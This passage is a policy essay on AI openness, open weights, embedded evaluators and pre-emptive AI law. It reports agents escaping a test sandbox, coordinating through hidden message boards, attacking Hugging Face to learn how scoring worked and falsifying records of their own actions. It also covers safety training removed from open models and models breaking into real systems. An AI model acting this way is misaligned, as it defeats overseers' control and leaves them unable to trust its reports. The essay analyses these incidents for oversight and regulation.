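Leading companies have since become much more secretive about their methods. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training details, citing both competition and safety. But secrecy has not given any of these companies the long lead that Bostrom hoped a careful developer might use. The leaders might therefore lose less by publishing everything than his argument implies, although publishing would help developers who are further behind, and there are many more of them.

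Safety techniques are also hard to separate from the rest of AI research. The training that makes chatbots refuse dangerous requests grew out of the same research that made them follow instructions well enough to be sold as products.

### When publishing helps attackers

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) whether publishing AI research makes misuse more or less likely. They thought it depended on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well they could use it, and whether defenders had an effective fix they could spread easily. People in computer security usually favor publishing software flaws after giving the software's maker some time to repair them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting this practice. A company can send every user a patch for a software flaw, but if somebody publishes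 a better way to imitate voices over the telephone, no similar fix can protect the people who answer the calls.

A small calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose attackers have a chance *p* of discovering a weakness by themselves. Once defenders know about it, they can protect a share *f* of the targets before any attack, but until then they protect none. If the harm from attacking every target is 1, the expected harm is

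- *p* if the discoverer stays silent
- 1 − *f* if the discoverer tells everyone
- *p* × (1 − *f*) if the discoverer tells only the defenders

If *p* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.9, as for an easily patched program, the harm is 0.3 under silence and 0.1 under publication. If *f* is only 0.2, the harm under publication rises to 0.8, so silence, still at 0.3, is much better. Telling only the defenders is best in both cases, at 0.03 and 0.24, provided they can keep the secret, which becomes less likely as their number grows. When the target is the general public, the discoverer can't warn the defenders without telling everybody.

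### Open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up all control over it. Supporters see this as the main attraction. No company can cut users off or quietly change how the model behaves, and no government can do so by pressuring one company. Researchers can examine the model's internals and repeat each other's experiments on a version that stays the same.

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back after release. A company that finds a fault in a model it hosts can correct it for every user and can ban people who misuse it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in attacks on about thirty organizations. Keeping the model closed had not prevented the attacks, but it let Anthropic notice them and close the accounts. With open weights there are no accounts to close, and the safeguards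 inside the model are easy to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

OpenAI tried to measure this danger before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a capable attacker might. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the method and published its recommendations along with OpenAI's response.

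This test was sensible for one release but is a weak rule for a whole industry. If it allows each new open model to be 5 percent better than the best one already available, ten releases in a row could pass, and the last would be 63 percent better than the starting point. At some stage a developer has to decide whether the total increase is acceptable, and by then nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

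Some safeguards survive better than others. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but it could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. This approach seems much less promising for hacking, because the necessary skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

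Open models follow closed ones so closely that a company that keeps a dangerous model closed probably gains only months, which it can use to help defenders prepare. It shouldn't count on more time unless the developers of open models hold back too.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates both sides of the argument. OpenAI afterward deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they could not query the model and had to work out from its records why it had behaved that way.

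### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident began on July 7, when OpenAI started a test of hacking ability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many on tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which cut them off on July 13.

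People inside OpenAI had some earlier signs of trouble. Several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI also said that a model had first gained administrator access to the internal system on June 26, eleven days before the test. Neither statement establishes when staff noticed, but August's account that teams had seen warning signs for weeks suggests that some of them noticed before the attack.

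The break-in was public knowledge by late July. Outsiders first heard about the message boards in training in early August, about three months after the boards appeared, when OpenAI described them in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI also said in the talk that agents had kept compromising its own systems after July 13. The fullest account came on August 26.

An earlier warning would probably have helped a lot, because similar message boards have turned up in incidents at other companies, whose engineers could have looked for them in June. Attackers would have gained little from knowing that AI agents sometimes leave each other notes. Of the disclosures in the table, prompt incident reports to regulators and other developers perhaps have the best ratio of benefit to risk, provided that the prospect of lawsuits doesn't make companies look less carefully for incidents.

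Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned on two. OpenAI at first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, for a total of about 1,300. The additional transcripts considerably changed their understanding of the incident. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scoring worked, and less to steal answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. About 7 percent of the agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments.

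The agents had studied a published paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check how they got their answers, but OpenAI hadn't set up that check. Anyone who publishes the details of a safety test now has to assume that the AI taking the test may read them.

The investigation had serious limits, which the investigators disclosed. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, which left out how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in its work but no deception, and they weren't confident that they would have noticed deception. They also admitted that they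 had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in when they made some editorial judgments.

METR had asked for more than this on July 28, when it proposed investigations that would also look for the root cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehavior and whether the planned remedies would work. This could take weeks or months. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for independence. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American plane crash investigators have, required by law if necessary.

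Even so, the investigation gave outsiders facts they could not have got any other way. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

Outside review can also turn up incidents that a company has missed. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during three tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found some that the search had missed, including one that showed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The fourth incident had gone unreported for about seven months because nobody at Anthropic knew about it, so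 a law requiring companies to report incidents would not have helped unless it also required them to search for them.

Outside testers can cause incidents as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its own report on August 4 and has stopped giving models such access as standard practice.

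### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic more closely than outsiders usually examine any AI company. It began by reviewing the company's assessments of its own risks. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that one assessment did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of the survey's size and wording.

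The review that METR published on October 20 reached a more favorable conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that METR's own methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it didn't, and it removed nothing.

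In November METR published a much deeper study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data, and took free computing credits but no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

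The estimate is uncertain. Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tasks had clear answers, so the results may not apply to messier work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is Bostrom's long-run concern, and it is a respectable reason. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial secrets would say the same thing, and the public can't tell which motive is the real one. METR was at least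 able to disclose that the evidence was missing and describe in general terms what kind it was.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version stated that AI was accelerating the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it made the result sound more certain than Anthropic thought it was.

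In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. METR's criticism may have had some influence, though the filing didn't attribute the decision to it.

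Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies learn from each other mainly through public documents, because sharing details in private is socially and legally awkward. Publication could also let outside scientists contribute, and they have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra doubts that there is much to "verify" yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove.

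By that standard, the November study partly failed. Anthropic could improve on it by showing the redacted evidence to a government agency or a second group of evaluators, who could check METR's conclusions without revealing anything to other developers. The public would still have to trust somebody, but it would no longer depend on one organization's judgment.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's embedded evaluators are outsiders meant to solve this problem by seeing nearly everything and publishing what is safe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun working under these terms. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The evaluators have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors,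 and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes under this arrangement. It can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November study, which had started two months before the announcement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The new terms should let METR publish more, but it isn't clear how much more, because much of the evidence about the speed of research could count as model design.

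Amodei modeled this arrangement on bank supervisors, who have a legal right to see a bank's records, and regulators can fine the bank or remove its managers. Embedded AI evaluators have none of that power, as Karpf objected. But METR can tell the public what it finds, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are confidential by law.

Inspectors with access and legal power can still fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Inspectors also need a deadline for fixing each problem and the willingness to enforce it.

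In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks many of those staff would fail the independence tests that accountants must pass. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the task, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

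The most serious problem is that evaluators depend on AI companies for access. As long as that access is a favor, evaluators have a reason to avoid giving offense, as the Hugging Face investigators more or less admitted. The other problems are easier to fix. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can hire more people, and it could keep staff with close ties to a company off reviews of that company. METR's published record is better than one would expect from Gyges's argument. It has told Anthropic that the company's reasoning was inadequate, and it has found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. But we can't tell from that record whether METR ever decided not to publish something.

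Who pays the evaluators is a separate problem. METR doesn't charge for its assessments, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Banks also pay for much of their own supervision, through compulsory fees, but the examiners are protected because a bank can't choose them, dismiss them or withhold the money. An industry fund with an independent board could offer AI evaluators similar protection without waiting for a new regulator.

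Every evaluator with deep access is also a new target for spies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Six people working on Anthropic's laptops probably add little risk, but if every company admitted several teams of evaluators, each team would need security as good as the company's.

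## Laws made before the harm

Evaluators can find out what an AI company is doing, but they can't forbid it. Governments can, and the fifth step of the argument is that they should put laws against dangerous uses of AI in place before the harm happens. Such laws are pre-emptive limits. Federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is a separate dispute in the United States, but the two overlap when Congress considers using federal preemption to cancel pre-emptive limits that states have already passed.

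### Reasons to legislate early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Because he thought nobody could forecast well enough to regulate everything from the start, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could correct cheaply once they discovered a mistake. By that standard, the "off switch" that Barnett and Scher want is a better early law than a detailed code, since it would let a government act on what it learns later.

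The advice to wait for conclusive evidence assumes that people can still correct the mistake if waiting turns out to be wrong. Nobody can take back published weights or undo an epidemic, whereas a legislature can repeal an unnecessary law. This is a reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but not a decisive one. Unnecessary laws can last for decades if somebody profits from them, and laws can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a delayed treatment.

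The usual alternative to early law is liability, which lets a company act freely and makes it pay for any damage. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the damage, or when it might escape a lawsuit because its victims couldn't prove who had harmed them. AI is an extreme case on both sides, because the companies know far more than any regulator and the damage could far exceed what they own.

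Suppose a safety measure costs a company $3 billion and cuts the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The accident would do $1 trillion of damage, so the measure prevents $10 billion of expected harm and is well worth its cost. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, the measure lowers its expected payments by $1 billion. A rule that excuses careful companies would strengthen the incentive, since a company that took the measure would avoid the full $2 billion it could otherwise expect to pay, but that is still less than the $3 billion cost. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but insurers' money is limited too, and no lawsuit could follow an accident that killed everyone.

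The speed of AI progress makes it more urgent to write laws in advance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues for drafting rules early even if nobody passes them yet. He expects governments to try to slow AI eventually, and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out how to define and enforce a slowdown by then.

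Governments have sometimes banned a technology before it did harm. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had begun to use them in battle. The ban was fairly easy to write because it covered only weapons designed for one purpose and still allowed range-finders and other military lasers. It is much harder to define as precisely which AI systems will escape their developers' control.

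### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and anyone who wants to restrict one should have to show it will do serious harm. He thinks a society that guards against every imaginable disaster also loses benefits nobody predicted. He prefers remedies after harm occurs, such as lawsuits and laws against fraud. His main example is the internet. In the 1990s the US government didn't require permission to start an online business, and American companies came to lead the world.

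Thierer allows exceptions for harms that are likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so he and the supporters of early AI laws disagree more about evidence than about principle. No AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company when he wrote the book, but several have since. These incidents make it harder to dismiss loss of control as hypothetical, though they don't show that a catastrophe is likely. His default of waiting for proof is also least reliable for the worst harms, because the proof might arrive only with the catastrophe.

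He is more convincing when he warns that legislators don't understand what they are regulating. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind. It dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the speed limits until 1896, ten years after Karl Benz patented his motor car.

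The European Union had a similar problem with its AI Act. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT appeared the following year and had no single intended use, so negotiators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Because a bill was already under way, they agreed on the new chapter by the end of 2023, which is quick for a law covering so many countries.

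Regulatory capture is another reason for doubt. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of doing this by supporting AI rules. Companies can also use their influence to weaken a rule. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a draft order on AI in May 2026 would have given the US government 90 days to review powerful models before release. President Trump postponed signing it after the industry objected, and the order he signed in June allowed 30 days. The risk of capture is therefore as much a reason to expect weak rules as burdensome ones. Legislators can reduce part of this risk by exempting small companies, which can't afford large compliance departments.

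### What a limit can attach to

A legislature that wants to act early has to decide what to restrict. It could forbid certain uses of AI, restrict certain models, regulate how developers work, limit computation, or slow the research.

| What the law restricts | Example | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | A ban on scoring citizens by their social behavior | Deliberate abuse of AI | Does nothing about harm that nobody chose |
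| A model | No release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon | Misuse and accidents after release | Tests can miss an ability, and accidents can happen before release |
| A developer's conduct | A duty to isolate models during dangerous tests | Accidents inside the company | Inspectors need deep access |
| Computation | A cap on the computing power a company uses for research | Fast growth in every ability, including unforeseen ones | Also stops harmless research |
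| The pace of research | A wait before a new model can help build the next | AI that improves itself faster than people can check it | Somebody has to define "new" and "help" |

A ban on a use is the easiest for the public to understand and interferes least with everyone else, but legislators have to think of the use in advance. A limit on computation works even if nobody knows which ability will turn out to be dangerous, but it stops much more harmless work than a ban on a use does.

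The compromise of restricting particular models depends on tests that may reveal little about how dangerous a model is. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, as reported by PPC Land, points out that a model that seems unremarkable when tested alone could become a powerful hacking tool once connected to other software. A definition covering every such combination would overwhelm the few people able to do the testing.

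*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company use at most 15 percent of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, whereas the MIRI draft sets thresholds on computation. Companies would report how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the reports. The company in the paper's example uses 64 percent for such research, so it would have to move about three-quarters of that computing power to other work, such as serving customers or safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive speedup in AI progress by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable. Because the cap applies only to the share, a company that doubled its supply of chips could double its capabilities research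 without breaking the rule.

### Why laws against misuse are not enough

People who want to guide AGI instead of stopping it usually talk about banning dangerous uses, because such bans don't restrict research. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, the state can punish that person, as well as a company that sold the chatbot without reasonable safeguards.

In the Hugging Face break-in, however, nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack the company. The main American law on computer crime punishes people who intentionally get into computers without permission, and no person had that intention. Even a much heavier penalty for hacking would not have changed what the agents did.

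To prevent the attack, a law would have had to regulate what OpenAI did beforehand, which was internal research on models it had not released. The law might have set standards for isolating the test, required staff to watch the agents, and made OpenAI stop when they got out. Supporters of the argument can reply that chemical laboratories also have safety rules, and nobody says those rules suppress chemistry. That is a good reply for containment rules, which are much like the National Institutes of Health's rules for gene splicing.

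The answer is weaker if a company can't contain a model at all. The law must then either tolerate the danger or ban the company from training or running the model until the company can contain it. This ban would suppress research in the sense used here, even though it would cover only one model for a limited time. A limit on the pace of research goes further, because it is meant to reduce the amount of a certain kind of research. The third and fifth steps of the argument therefore conflict. Kurzweil avoided the conflict in 2000 by accepting narrow prohibitions, and people who make the argument today need to do the same if they want their laws to cover loss of control.

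### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline for American legislation, published in November 2026, is a good test of whether anyone can write such a law without ending up with a ban. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
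2. Government agencies, or outside organizations with a government licence, would test frontier models. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and could also block its training or use inside the company.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
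5. The law would set thresholds of capability. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond them unless its safety and security had improved to match.

These rules all govern developers rather than punish people for misusing AI, and most of them apply before a model reaches the public. The rules on risk assessments and evaluators let a company study what it likes, as long as it explains its work and lets others examine it. The power to block internal training, the waiting period and the thresholds restrict research.

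Amodei opposes a pause, but he wants companies to stop training a particular model if it fails a test. A company ordered to stop training its best model would have paused. Supporters of a general halt differ from him mainly in that he would have companies stop only after a failed test. Lifland wants them to stop now and prove that it is safe to resume. That is a large difference in timing and in who has to prove what, but both proposals would need a government that could find out what a company was training and make it stop.

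A government could also misuse the power to block models. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who worried that even a voluntary review could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. A compulsory review would give the government more power to do this. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring these risks is so poor, but would still rather have the government make those judgments than the companies.

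The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, in which its staff can use a new model for safety and security work from the first day but must wait to use it for research meant to make later models more capable.

A simple calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose a new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one did, and they must wait *L* months before using it. In those months they do only as much as the new model would have let them do in *L*/*s* months. The wait therefore lengthens the work on the next model by

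*L* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the wait is three months and the new model makes research 10 percent faster, the delay is about eight days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the delay is a month and a half. The rule therefore delays companies little while AI helps only slightly, and delays them most when AI is speeding up its own development. But the delay can never be longer than the wait, however much the model speeds up research.

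Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are very uncertain, and they depend on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version would apply only to "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies use for research. Auditors could probably count chips more reliably than judge whether safety had kept up with capability.

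In early December 2026, California legislators introduced a bill that combines a waiting period with such a cap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its co-sponsors. The bill would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research. Both limits would start on April 1, 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify how long the wait would be or what share of computing power a company could use.

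The bill's supporters have found several ways around it. Models below 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt, and because training methods keep improving, a company could probably build a new small model better at research than the older large models it was still allowed to use. Startups that the bill doesn't cover could do research with a frontier company's newest model and pass the results back. The companies' reports wouldn't need an independent check until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap began. The timing is as tight as Collingridge would have predicted. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project thinks there is an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would start.

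### What the law requires now

Existing laws are much milder than these proposals. The strictest is the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned certain uses of AI, including manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm, exploiting someone's age or disability, scoring people by their social behavior so that others treat them unfairly, and indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build a recognition database. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. These bans apply before any harm occurs, but they limit only how people use AI, and none addresses a system that acts against its developer's intentions.

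The act's rules for general-purpose models come closer. Every developer must document its models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole European market or public. Its developer must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. August was right that the incident rule for high-risk systems doesn't start until December 2027, but developers of these large models have had their own reporting duty since August 2025. The definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but it may not cover a break-in that did little lasting damage.

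The companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of the risks they must assess. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide sales.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, report critical safety incidents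 within 15 days, and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 addresses loss of control mostly after the harm, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The agents at OpenAI that falsified records of their own actions might meet that test, but OpenAI could argue that the deception was too minor. The law also leaves each company to write its own safety plan, so a company can comply by following a weak one.

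New York's RAISE Act will apply similar rules from January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office to oversee developers. The version legislators first passed would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this prohibition, the bill's only true limit, with duties to disclose.

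| Law | Main duties | Who has them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Avoid the listed uses | Sellers and users of AI in the EU | €35 million or 7% of worldwide sales |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation |
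| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| US order of June 2026 | None; companies may offer models for review | Volunteers | None |

For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, the maximum European fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models would be $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million fine would equal about ten minutes of sales. The California fine could embarrass a company, but it wouldn't outweigh the months of progress the company could lose in a race by complying.

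The state legislators who sponsored these laws in New York, Illinois and California don't consider them sufficient. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the frontier companies to agree immediately on a common plan for pacing AI development that outsiders could verify. They still wanted governments to act, but thought AI would probably advance faster than governments could. So even these advocates of early law returned to voluntary cooperation, which has problems under antitrust law.

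### The fight over state laws

The federal government has mostly tried to prevent strict regulation. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The California Attorney General's Office sent several letters opposing the idea, and the Senate rejected it that July. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so this put pressure on the states but didn't settle whether they could enforce their AI laws.

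In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to go further. Its proposal would let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud, but would stop them from regulating AI development or penalizing developers when others use their models to break the law. Congress would create no new body to write AI rules. If Congress agreed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which set limits before harm occurs, would probably be invalid, leaving mainly remedies that come afterward, such as state lawsuits under older laws. Shavell's analysis suggests that those remedies are weakest for the largest disasters.

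Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override the states only on more ordinary questions such as deepfakes and the labeling of AI content. The case for a single national rule is stronger on those questions because fifty different labeling standards would be a nuisance, whereas additional state safety laws might help prevent a catastrophe.

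The order of June 2, 2026 set up a federal review of frontier models. Companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that this part of it does not authorize compulsory licensing. President Biden had required developers to share safety tests, but Trump revoked that rule on his first day back in office. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

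Careful companies will probably take part in a voluntary review, but careless ones lose nothing by refusing. That June, Amodei asked for compulsory testing that would also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The order would have done little against the July break-in, because the agents escaped during OpenAI's internal testing and the review happens only when a company is preparing to release a model. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

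### The first tests

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than frontier AI, but not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the unfair competition law lets it rely on violations of other laws.

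The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards while it trains and tests models, and because it ran these tests in an environment the agents could escape. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks while assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of withholding details about these incidents despite subpoenas. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

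These are allegations, and a court has yet to rule on them. But the case shows that a state can try to hold a company liable for loss of control without proving that anyone intended harm. Public nuisance law is also more forward-looking than ordinary liability, because a court can order a company to stop creating a danger. If California wins, a judge might write safety rules for OpenAI's research. Those rules would bind only one company, and the judge would have less technical help than a regulator. The suit also came four months after the attack, a delay that was tolerable for this break-in but would be too long in a catastrophe.

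Florida sued OpenAI in June, before California did. The state accused the company and Sam Altman of selling ChatGPT while concealing its dangers, including to children, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. That suit concerned a product already on the market, which is a familiar setting for liability claims.

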